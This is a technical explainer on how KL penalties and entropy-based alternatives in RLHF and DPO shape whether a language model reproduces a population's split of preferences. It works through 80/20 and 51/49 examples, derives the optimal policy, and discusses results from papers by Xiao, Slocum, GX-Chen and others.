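# KL penalties and their alternatives in RLHF: which ones reproduce the preferences of different groups

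## Reward models, penalties and the aim of matching group preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question. A second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Developers usually reduce the score by a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting version. The standard penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

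The penalty affects how a model answers questions on which people disagree. If 80% of a population favours one answer and 20% favours another, the same comparisons can produce a model that gives the two answers 80% and 20% of the time, or one that nearly always gives the majority's answer, depending on the penalty's form and strength. Researchers have proposed other penalties, some of them designed to reproduce such splits. Whether they succeed depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what the comparisons recorded.

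### The stages of RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and writes by sampling from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the distribution is called a policy and written π, so π(A) is the probability of answer A.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that later papers treat as standard. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate answers that the contractors had written. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref, and the penalty later measures distance from it. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs and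 used them to train a reward model, a network which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The last stage, policy optimisation, needs no new human labels. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers now add other stages to these. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF largely contributes style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People plausibly differ most on these same matters.

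### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison records only which of two answers somebody liked better. To turn many comparisons into scores, RLHF borrows the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which makes the probability of preferring A to B depend on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this model to train simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of short video clips. They likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and adding ten to every score changes nothing because only the differences matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,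 calls the model deliberately minimal. It gives a workable likelihood for comparisons, but using it does not imply that human values really are a single number.

A small example makes the rest of the argument concrete. Take one prompt with two possible answers, A and B, where 80% of people favour A and 20% favour B. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). Reward-model training looks for the d that makes the observed labels most probable, which means minimising

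L(d) = −0.8 ln σ(d) − 0.2 ln σ(−d).

The slope of this function is σ(d) − 0.8, which is zero when d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. A reward model that fits the comparisons perfectly therefore represents the 80/20 split as a reward gap of 1.386. Real data are sparser. In Ouyang et al.'s InstructGPT work, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so most pairs show no split on their own and the reward model has to learn the split from similar prompts.

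The Plackett–Luce model extends this to more than two answers. The probability that somebody puts answer y first is exp r(y) divided by the sum of exp r over all the answers. If three answers have exp r equal to 5, 3 and 2, people choose them first 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. For a full ranking, the same rule applies to the remaining answers, so if the first of these three is ranked first, the other two come second 60% and 40% of the time. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fitted their reward model in this form, using labellers' choices of the best of four continuations of a text.

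### What reward alone does to a 51/49 split

Now let the policy maximise its average reward with no penalty at all. In the two-answer example the average is

π(A) r(A) + π(B) r(B) = r(B) + d · π(A),

a straight line in π(A). If d is positive the line rises all the way, and the maximum sits at π(A) = 1. The size of d plays no part in where the maximum lies. An 80/20 split gives a gap of 1.386 and a 51/49 split gives a gap of 0.04, and in both cases the best policy answers A every time.

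*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with the 51/49 case and then states the general result for any number of responses. It assumes a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution and an optimiser that reaches the exact maximum. Real training falls short of both. Stopping early leaves some probability on B, but how much depends on the learning rate and the stopping point as well as on the split. The reward model can represent the 51/49 split exactly, but the optimiser loses that information by maximising the reward.

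Always answering A can be reasonable. If users come at random from the 80/20 population and the model cannot tell them apart, it gives 80% of them the answer they favour, while matching the split gives only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them theirs. Matching the split lowers average approval, so it needs another justification. One is that the maximising policy never gives the minority the answer it favours. Another is that some uses require knowing the proportions. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90/10 split among customers and a 20/80 split call for different menus.

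### Why developers added a penalty

The penalty came from elsewhere. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. In that paper the prior was a sequence model trained on data, and the point was to add some desired properties to its output while staying close to what the model had already learned. RLHF kept the same shape of objective:

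maximise the average of r under π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, as scored by a sentiment classifier. Without a KL penalty, the published samples for three unrelated passages were all the same string of words, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated the output 99.97% positive on average. The team also tried a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are. The output varied more but was still gibberish, so the bonus could not replace the KL penalty in keeping the text readable.

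The other stated reason for the penalty is that the reward model learned from a limited range of text and can go badly wrong outside it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the penalty two purposes: deterring the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and keeping responses close to those on which the reward model trained. Ouyang and colleagues mention only the second purpose, which is to prevent overoptimisation, where the learned reward rises but the responses move away from what people want. The penalty does even this imperfectly. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

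None of these lists includes reproducing the shares of opinion in a population. The closest item is the worry about collapse, which concerns variety. The same papers discuss disagreement between groups as a question about whom to hire. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the labellers to include people from affected groups whenever a task is contested. Ouyang and colleagues, whose labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, doubted that the average labeller's preference was always the right target. They suggested giving more weight to members of a minority when a text affects that minority most. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a doctoral thesis, describes the motivation for the KL penalty as still not widely understood.

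### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities recur below. All use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats, and each sum is over the possible responses y.

- Entropy: H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y). It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and largest when all responses are equally likely.
- Cross-entropy: H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y). It is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference policy makes improbable.
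- KL divergence: KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Splitting the logarithm in the last formula gives the identity

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

A KL penalty with coefficient β adds β times the policy's entropy to the reward and subtracts β times its cross-entropy with the reference policy. The first term favours spreading probability over more responses, and the second favours responses the reference policy already made likely. This is why Ziegler and colleagues could say that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, although an entropy bonus alone had given them gibberish.

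The running example uses three alternative reference policies. The first splits 50/50 between A and B. The second splits 90/10, favouring the majority's answer, A, more strongly than the population does. The third splits 10/90, favouring B. The table gives the divergence from each reference policy for two policies, one that answers 80/20, like the population, and one that always answers A.

| Reference policy (A/B) | Cross-entropy of the 80/20 policy | Entropy of the 80/20 policy | KL of the 80/20 policy | KL of the always-A policy |
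|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 90/10 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 | 0.105 |
| 10/90 | 1.863 | 0.500 | 1.363 | 2.303 |

The penalty for a policy that matches the population is positive in every row, and it would be zero only if the reference policy were itself 80/20. The population's split enters the objective only through the reward, not the divergence, and the policy that balances the two depends on β and π_ref as well as on people's preferences.

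The order of the two policies also matters. RLHF uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), known as the reverse KL. With a 50/50 reference, this penalty is 0.693 for the always-A policy. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), would be infinite for the same policy, because the policy gives B zero probability and the reference gives it one half.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of diversity in language models tend to conflate several goals. The weakest is varied output, which entropy measures, but high entropy is no evidence that a model reflects anybody's views. In the example, the most varied policy is 50/50, which over-represents the minority. A policy that answers 20/80, which swaps the majority and minority, has the same entropy as one that answers 80/20.

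Preference matching requires a policy's response probabilities to equal the choice probabilities that the reward model implies. For two responses whose rewards differ by ln 4, those probabilities are 80% and 20%. Xiao and colleagues introduced this target, and they call the opposite outcome, in which a policy almost never produces a response that a minority prefers, preference collapse.

Population matching instead requires the policy's probabilities to equal the shares of an actual population that favour each response. This coincides with matching the reward model only if the reward model accurately represents the population's preferences. Suppose the labellers had split 70/30 on a question where the public splits 80/20. The fitted reward gap would be ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847, and a policy that matched the reward model perfectly would answer 70/30. Such a difference is plausible. Ouyang and colleagues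 describe their labellers as mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and say that the group does not represent everyone the models affect. Labellers also do not choose freely, because managers and clients often decide which values the labels should put first (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*).

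A model can match a population's overall preferences exactly and still be wrong for every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one choosing A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' distributions still matches the overall 50/50 split but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. The 80/20 example could likewise describe a population in which one group is unanimous for A and another, equally large, splits 60/40. A model that answers 80/20 to everyone would then match the overall split but be off by 20 points for each group. Matching each named group's distribution is a separate aim, and it requires the model to have some information about whom it is answering for.

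These aims map only loosely onto the terms of pluralistic alignment, the study of how AI systems should handle differences in values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, possibly within a single response. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a perspective or group when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

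Population matching is distributional pluralism. Serving named groups combines it with steering, because the prompt has to specify the group and the answers then have to follow that group's shares. The scheme has no separate category for preference matching, because its standard is a reward model, or for variety for its own sake. Under Overton pluralism, a model can cover every view with zero entropy by always replying with the same text, which sets out the cases for both A and B. RLHF may well push models towards such replies if labellers like them, but the two-answer example leaves that option out.

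The choice of penalty affects distributional pluralism more directly than other forms of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations and piloting surveys, but they warn that a distributionally pluralistic model will voice harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Someone must also specify the population in advance, which is easy for a survey of one country. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general-purpose chatbot should match, but they leave the question open.

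## What the KL penalty does to a split in preferences

For any reward model, reference policy and penalty strength β, exactly one policy maximises the RLHF objective, and it has a short formula. We can use it to calculate what an 80/20 split in people's preferences becomes in the model's answers.

### The target distribution

Written as sums over responses y, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

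The reward r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is nearly a probability distribution. It is never negative, but over all responses it adds up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and with π* in place the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

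Z depends on the rewards, the reference policy and β, but not on π, so training can change only the last term. That term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. This makes π* the target distribution, the policy that training would reach if it worked perfectly. Xiao and colleagues prove this in much the same way.

The last line contains a KL divergence from π to π*, which is separate from the penalty's divergence from π to π_ref. As Lambert explains, this kind of divergence counts only the responses the policy produces, so a policy can settle on one peak of the target and ignore the others. People often cite this "mode-seeking" behavior as the reason RLHF narrows a model's output. It matters most when the policy is too rigid to fit its target. A single bell curve can fit only one peak of a two-peaked distribution, but a policy that can set the probability of each answer separately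 can match both. In the two-answer example, the policy can match π* exactly, so any collapse must come from π* itself.

### Two distortions

Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by the other's, which leaves

ln [π*(A) / π*(B)] = ln [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / β.

If a fraction p of people prefer A and the reward model fits them perfectly, the reward gap is ln [p / (1 − p)]. In terms of odds, then,

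odds of A under π* = (odds of A under π_ref) × (odds of A among people)^(1/β).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) states the same result as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β), where p is now the share of people who prefer y. The exponent 1/β exaggerates people's odds of preferring one response to another when β is below 1 and flattens them when β is above 1. Multiplying the result by the reference policy's odds gives the model's odds.

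For the 80/20 population, whose odds are 4 to 1, the target distribution gives answer A these shares:

| β | 50/50 reference | 90/10 reference | 10/90 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 95% | 18% |
| 1 | 80% | 97% | 31% |
| 0.63 | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.99999% | 99.999% |

Only one cell matches the population's 80/20 split: the one with β = 1 and an even reference policy, where neither distortion occurs. With a 90/10 reference policy at the same β, the population's odds of 4 are multiplied by the reference policy's odds of 9, which gives 36 to 1, or a split of about 97/3. At β = 0.1, the odds of 4 become 4¹⁰, a little over a million to one, and the choice among the three reference policies makes little difference.

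In the 10/90 column, the two answers are equally likely at β = ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.63, where the reward gap divided by β exactly offsets the reference policy's bias toward B. At β ≈ 0.39 the column reaches 80/20, but this is a coincidence that does not carry over to other questions. With the same reference policy and the same β, a question on which people split 60/40 would come out at about 24/76. In the 90/10 column, no β gives 80/20, because the share of A starts at 90% and only rises as the penalty weakens.

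Preference matching on every question therefore requires β = 1 and a reference policy that makes all candidate responses equally likely. Xiao and colleagues point out that no pretrained or fine-tuned language model does this.

The effect of β also shows up in the objective. With r(B) = 0 and the 50/50 reference, at β = 1 the policy that matches the 80/20 split has an average reward of 1.109 and a penalty of 0.193, for a total of 0.916. The policy that always answers A has a reward of 1.386 and a penalty of 0.693, for a total of 0.693. At β = 0.1 the penalties shrink to a tenth, and the totals are 1.090 for the matching policy and 1.317 for the one that always answers A, so an optimiser that finds the one-sided policy is working correctly.

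### The strengths that developers use

Slocum and colleagues say that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1 in both RLHF and direct preference optimisation. These values raise people's odds of choosing one answer over another to a power between 10 and 100. Their example is a survey question on how best to reduce income inequality, where 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference policy gives the four options equal probability and β = 0.1, the target distribution chooses the minimum wage about 99.996% of the time.

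These figures assume that the reward model's scale is correct. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves π* unchanged, so a value of β means little unless we know the units of the reward. Xiao and colleagues qualify their own case on this point, noting that reward models are usually imperfect and that β may then serve to calibrate the rewards. That could well be true of some systems, but it is a weak defence of β = 0.1. A tenfold correction would be right only if the reward model shrank every gap by a factor of ten, so that an 80/20 question was scored as roughly 53/47. Xiao and colleagues mainly worry about overfitting, which normally has the opposite effect. A reward model that memorises a pair with a single label makes the gap too large, and correcting that requires a β above 1.

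Slocum and colleagues offer a better justification for some sharpening. HH-RLHF, the public dataset of comparisons they train on, has a 37% rate of disagreement between raters, and researchers think much of it is random error. If one person in five chose B by mistake, a model that nearly always answers A is doing what a majority vote would do. This justification fails if the 20% actually preferred B, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two cases.

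### Why DPO has the same optimum

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It still produces the distortions, because its loss function comes from the formula for π*.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. First, solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.

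Then put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so β ln Z drops out:

P(A over B) = σ( β ln [π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β ln [π(B) / π_ref(B)] ).

DPO adjusts π until these probabilities fit the labels. If 80% of the labels favour A, the best fit makes the expression inside σ equal to ln 4, as in reward-model fitting. Rearranging gives the same log-ratio as before, ln [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (ln 4)/β. At β = 0.1 and a 50/50 reference, a perfectly trained DPO model also answers A about 99.9999% of the time. The argument about units is weaker for DPO because it fits its implied reward to the labels in Bradley–Terry units. If the fit is good, there is no separate miscalibrated reward for β to correct.

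Methods that share an optimum can still produce different trained models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, leaves open how a DPO policy generalises to new kinds of text compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward model. Also, when a pair has only one label, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever β is. In that case, either the policy's shared parameters limit the gap, because they tie the pair to similar pairs with different labels, or stopping training early does.

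### Whether to blame the reference policy or a small β

Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. both attribute preference collapse to the KL penalty, but to different parts of the formula.

Xiao and colleagues focus on the bias that comes from the reference policy. In their main argument, they set β = 1 and assume a reward model that represents people perfectly, but the bias remains. With a reference policy that splits 99/1, the 80/20 population becomes 99.7/0.3. With one that splits 1/99, the majority's answer appears only about 4% of the time, so the collapse can affect a majority as well as a minority. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, no finite reward can make the trained policy produce it.

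To find out whether reference policies are so lopsided, they generated two responses to each prompt in a dataset and compared the responses' probabilities under the reference policy. For both models they tested, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response usually had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were far more even. They suspect that length is the reason, but are not sure. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely.

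This explanation, if correct, makes the measurement less worrying for groups than it looks. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a drink suggestion. A model can recommend tea in thousands of wordings, each of them improbable, and the chance that it recommends tea is the sum over all of them. If every wording of the tea answer earns the same reward, and likewise for coffee, then the formula for π* applies to the recommendations as a whole, with π_ref(tea) standing for that sum. A reference policy could split evenly between tea and coffee while two sampled strings differ a thousandfold in probability because one is wordier. The experiment shows lopsidedness between strings, but how a minority fares depends on lopsidedness between opinions, which the experiment does not measure.

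Slocum and colleagues attribute the model's bias towards the majority mainly to the size of β. They write that the KL penalty itself causes this bias, which is an odd way to put it, since removing the penalty makes the bias total. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the bias to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The 50/50 column of the table fits that description, since the majority's share falls steadily as the penalty grows.

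Slocum and colleagues make a narrower point that still holds. β scales both the entropy and the cross-entropy parts of the penalty, so raising it to stop the exaggeration also strengthens any bias from the reference policy. They propose giving the two parts separate coefficients.

The two accounts are compatible. Xiao and colleagues accept in an appendix that a β below 1 also distorts the split, and note that at β = 0.1 a reward-model preference of more than 70% becomes more than 99%. Which distortion matters more depends on the question. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split adds 13.9 to the log-odds of A, and the reference policy would have to favour B by a million to one to offset it. A 51/49 split adds only 0.4, so the reference policy largely determines the outcome. A 90/10 reference policy leads to 93% for A, and a 10/90 reference policy leads to 14%. At β = 0.01, the exaggeration outweighs the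 reference policy even for a 51/49 split, and the same two reference policies lead to 99.8% and 86%.

If people prefer one of two synonyms by 51% to 49%, and the reference policy uses both equally often, the optimal policy picks the favoured word 98% of the time at β = 0.01 but only 60% at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that when people barely care which synonym a sentence uses, the optimal policy would pick one of them nearly every time. In this example, that is true at the smaller β but not at the larger one.

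### Equal rewards keep the reference policy's ratio

If people like two answers equally, the reward gap is zero, so the log-ratio of the answers' probabilities doesn't depend on β and equals the reference policy's. For example, if a population splits 50/50 and the reference policy splits 90/10, the trained policy also splits 90/10, whether β is 0.01, 1 or 100. Lowering β normally gives people's preferences more influence, but it has no effect when those preferences are evenly split.

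*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of two main explanations for narrow output, along with exponential sensitivity to small reward differences. The project page for the 2026 version uses β = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that strength, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely. The paper concludes that the target distribution depends jointly on the reward, the reference policy, and the kind and strength of the penalty. In common settings, most of that distribution's probability tends to gather in a single region of high reward, so the collapse follows from the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it.

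The equal-reward case comes from training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. On these tasks, the result means that a correct but unusual solution never becomes more likely relative to a correct and common one. Exact ties are rare on opinion questions, but near-ties behave almost the same way at moderate values of β, as the 51/49 example shows. Near-ties occur on exactly the questions where a population is most divided.

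The general condition for two answers to end up equally likely is

r(B) − r(A) = β (ln π_ref(A) − ln π_ref(B)).

GX-Chen and colleagues' first preprint (2025) tests this condition in a small simulation with two reward peaks. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference policy. The other had a reward of 1.0 but a log-probability of about −5.95. The condition predicts a tie at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy switched from favoring the first peak to favoring the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In this setting, lowering β moves the policy from the peak that is more likely under the reference policy to the one with the higher reward, and the two peaks share the probability only when β is near one particular value.

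The preprint also reports a test on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model had to produce either a 1 or a 2 at random and earned the same reward for both. Over a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the model already favoured before training.

GX-Chen and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but the result fits the theory only partly. The formula predicts that training should preserve the original ratio between 1 and 2, so it doesn't explain why a preference became near-certainty. Any run that settled on 2 also went against the target, which never favours the answer that is less likely under the reference policy. Something in the training process, and not only in the objective, must have pushed these runs toward a single answer.

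### Diversity compared with no penalty

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, describe a process that could do this. They study policy gradient, a basic reinforcement-learning method in which a model samples its own outputs and makes the rewarded ones more likely. When all correct outputs earn the same reward and the model no longer makes mistakes, the updates cancel out on average. But each update still makes the sampled output more likely to be sampled again, so the model gradually loses diversity even though the reward doesn't favour one correct output over another. Wang and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty, the model's expected distance from an even spread over correct choices never shrinks.

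The experiments used a tiny transformer that finds routes through a network of 100 nodes. It was first trained on ten random routes for each pair of start and end points, and then with policy gradient, using a reward of 1 for any valid route. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of different correct routes in 100 attempts kept falling until it produced only one route per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs then declined as well. With a KL penalty, the model still produced many routes, but its training accuracy was lower. Strengthening the penalty increased both the number of routes and the number of mistakes.

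This is the best argument for the penalty, but it depends on how capable the base model already is. At its stable point, the penalised model's probability for a valid next step is proportional to the base model's probability for that step, multiplied by an exponential term that depends on how often the step leads to success. If the base model rarely takes a good step, the penalty keeps that step from vanishing but also from becoming common. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the penalty to help when the base model is already capable and to hinder when it is weak.

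The experiment is less useful for studying group preferences. It measures only variety, and nobody in it prefers one valid route to another, so there is no population for the model to match. The penalty preserves the base model's tendencies to choose some equally good routes over others, which is the behaviour GX-Chen and colleagues criticise. Whether this is desirable depends on how good those tendencies were.

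*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that check reasoning step by step, claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, by which it means a policy that drops some answers altogether. If the reference policy gives every answer some probability, then so does the policy that maximises the objective, because exp(r/β) is never zero. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is very weak. At β = 0.1 and a 50/50 reference, the minority's answer has a probability of about one in a million, so a user who asked the question a thousand times would almost certainly never see it.

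### The penalty as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a reason to want π*. Bayes' rule takes a prior probability, multiplies it by the strength of the new evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, the penalty not only restrains the optimiser but also turns reward maximisation into a Bayesian update of the reference policy.

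Their appendix makes the analogy exact for β = 1. Rewards there never exceed zero, so exp r(y) can stand for the probability that a response is acceptable, for example that it contains nothing offensive. Then π* is the distribution of the reference policy's responses given that they are acceptable. One could sample from it without training, by drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with probability exp r(y).

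In the running example, such a filter keeps A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, 80% of the drafts that pass are A. If it produces A 90% of the time, 97% of the drafts that pass are A, because A was more common to begin with and also passes more often. At β = 0.1, every draft has to pass the same test ten times in a row, which happens about once in nine attempts for A and once in ten million for B.

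The filter is sensible when acceptability is something everybody wants. Multiplying prior and evidence also makes sense when A and B are rival claims about a fact. Somebody who is 90% confident in A and then receives independent evidence that favours it 4 to 1 should be about 97% confident. But if 80% of people prefer A, that share remains 80% however confident the reference policy was beforehand. The evidence is also not always independent. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors shaped both the reference policy and the reward, so their views could be counted twice.

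The Bayesian reading gives even less support to the small values of β in common use. Setting β to 0.1, for example, raises the evidence to the tenth power, which treats one set of comparisons as though it were ten independent sets with the same result. Korbak and colleagues call β a temperature and admit that their perspective gives little guidance on how to set such quantities. They also acknowledge that disagreement among annotators makes it hard to speak of a true reward.

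Their paper does make a useful distinction between modelling, which means choosing the distribution the language model should have, and inference, which means getting the model close to it. The drift that Wang and colleagues describe is a failure of inference, and better training could reduce it. Turning an 80/20 split in the population into a million to one is a failure of modelling. Better training would only bring the model closer to those odds, so a remedy has to change π*.

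## Penalties based on entropy

Two research teams have changed the balance between the entropy and cross-entropy terms of the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues keep the entropy term at a weight of 1 and remove the reference policy. Slocum and colleagues keep both terms and weight them separately. Either change can bring the two-answer example to 80/20 or close to it. On real text, however, both teams still needed the reference policy to keep sentences readable.

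### Working back from the target to the penalty

Xiao and colleagues call their method preference matching RLHF. They start from the policy they want and look for an objective that produces it. Suppose a prompt has k possible responses, with rewards r_i and probabilities π_i, and add to each reward an unknown function R of the response's probability. Training then has to

maximise Σ π_i [r_i + R(π_i)], subject to Σ π_i = 1.

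The constraint goes into a Lagrangian with multiplier λ:

L = Σ π_i [r_i + R(π_i)] + λ(Σ π_i − 1).

At the optimum the derivative with respect to each π_i is zero:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + λ = 0.

Preference matching requires π_i = exp r_i / Σ exp r_j. Taking logarithms gives r_i = ln π_i + c, where c is the same for every response, so

R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = −ln π_i + constant.

R has to work for any reward model, so this must hold at every probability between 0 and 1. With three or more responses the constant is also the same everywhere, because any two probabilities that add up to less than 1 can occur together. Differentiating removes it:

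πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0.

The first two terms are the second derivative of πR, so (πR)″ = −1/π. Integrating twice gives πR = −π ln π + C₁π + C₂, and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Averaged over the policy's own responses, −ln π becomes the entropy, C₁ stays constant, and C₂/π becomes the constant kC₂. The constants don't affect which policy is best, so the objective reduces to average reward plus entropy. The rearrangement that gave the KL optimum also turns this objective into ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*), with π* = exp(r) / Z. This is largest when π = π*, so the entropy term is sufficient as well as necessary.

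In the running example, the 80/20 policy earns an average reward of 1.109 and has an entropy of 0.500, for a total of 1.609. The policy that always answers A gets 1.386 + 0, and the 50/50 policy gets 0.693 + 0.693, so they tie at 1.386. The reference policy does not appear in the calculation, so the best policy is 80/20 for all three reference policies in the earlier tables.

Xiao and colleagues then allow R to differ between responses, so the comparison can include the KL penalty. Their condition lets C₂ vary from response to response but requires C₁ to stay the same. The KL penalty has β ln π_ref(y) in place of C₁, so it fails the condition unless the reference policy gives every response the same probability and β is 1.

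### Why the weight is exactly 1

Multiplying the entropy by a weight α changes the target to exp(r/α) / Z, which raises people's odds to the power 1/α. With α = 1/2, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and the majority's answer appears 94% of the time. With α = 2, the odds become 2 to 1, and the majority's answer appears 67% of the time. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning has used adjustable entropy bonuses like this for years, mostly to encourage exploration. Xiao and colleagues add a reason to fix the weight.

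The weight of 1 is correct only when rewards are in the Bradley–Terry model's units. As with β, a developer who doubles every reward has to double the weight. Developers often normalise rewards by dividing them by their spread, and they then have to divide the weight by the same number to preserve the match.

The 2024 preprint also extends the theorem to models of choice that replace exp r with some other increasing function g(r). This extension looks wrong, because its proof replaces g⁻¹(πS), where π is a probability and S is a sum, with g⁻¹(π) plus a constant, and that step holds only for exponentials. For example, if g(r) = r and the rewards are 4 for A and 1 for B, the policy should answer A 80% of the time and B 20%. The theorem's formula instead gives R(π) = −π/2, plus terms that don't affect the best policy, and the best policy under it always answers A.

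### What happened on real text

Preference matching RLHF failed when Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to language models. They measured the models' perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means that a model is about as uncertain about each token it writes as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2343.56 with preference matching and about 7 with a KL penalty. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 7.15 with preference matching and 5.48 with a KL penalty.

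The problem is worse than the Llama perplexity numbers indicate, because repetition is easy to predict and so keeps perplexity low. One published Llama output repeats the word "thank" hundreds of times, and another answers a question about migrating birds by giving the same wrong sentence twice.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that the number of possible responses is the cause. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which makes about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If roughly seven tokens make sense at each step, only about 10¹⁷ of those strings are readable. With no reference policy, each string's probability depends only on its reward, so the nonsense would have a higher total probability than the readable text unless the reward model scored it about 178 points lower. A gap of 1.386 is enough to represent an 80/20 split. Reward models learn from comparisons between fluent responses, so they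 would not learn a gap of 178 between readable text and nonsense.

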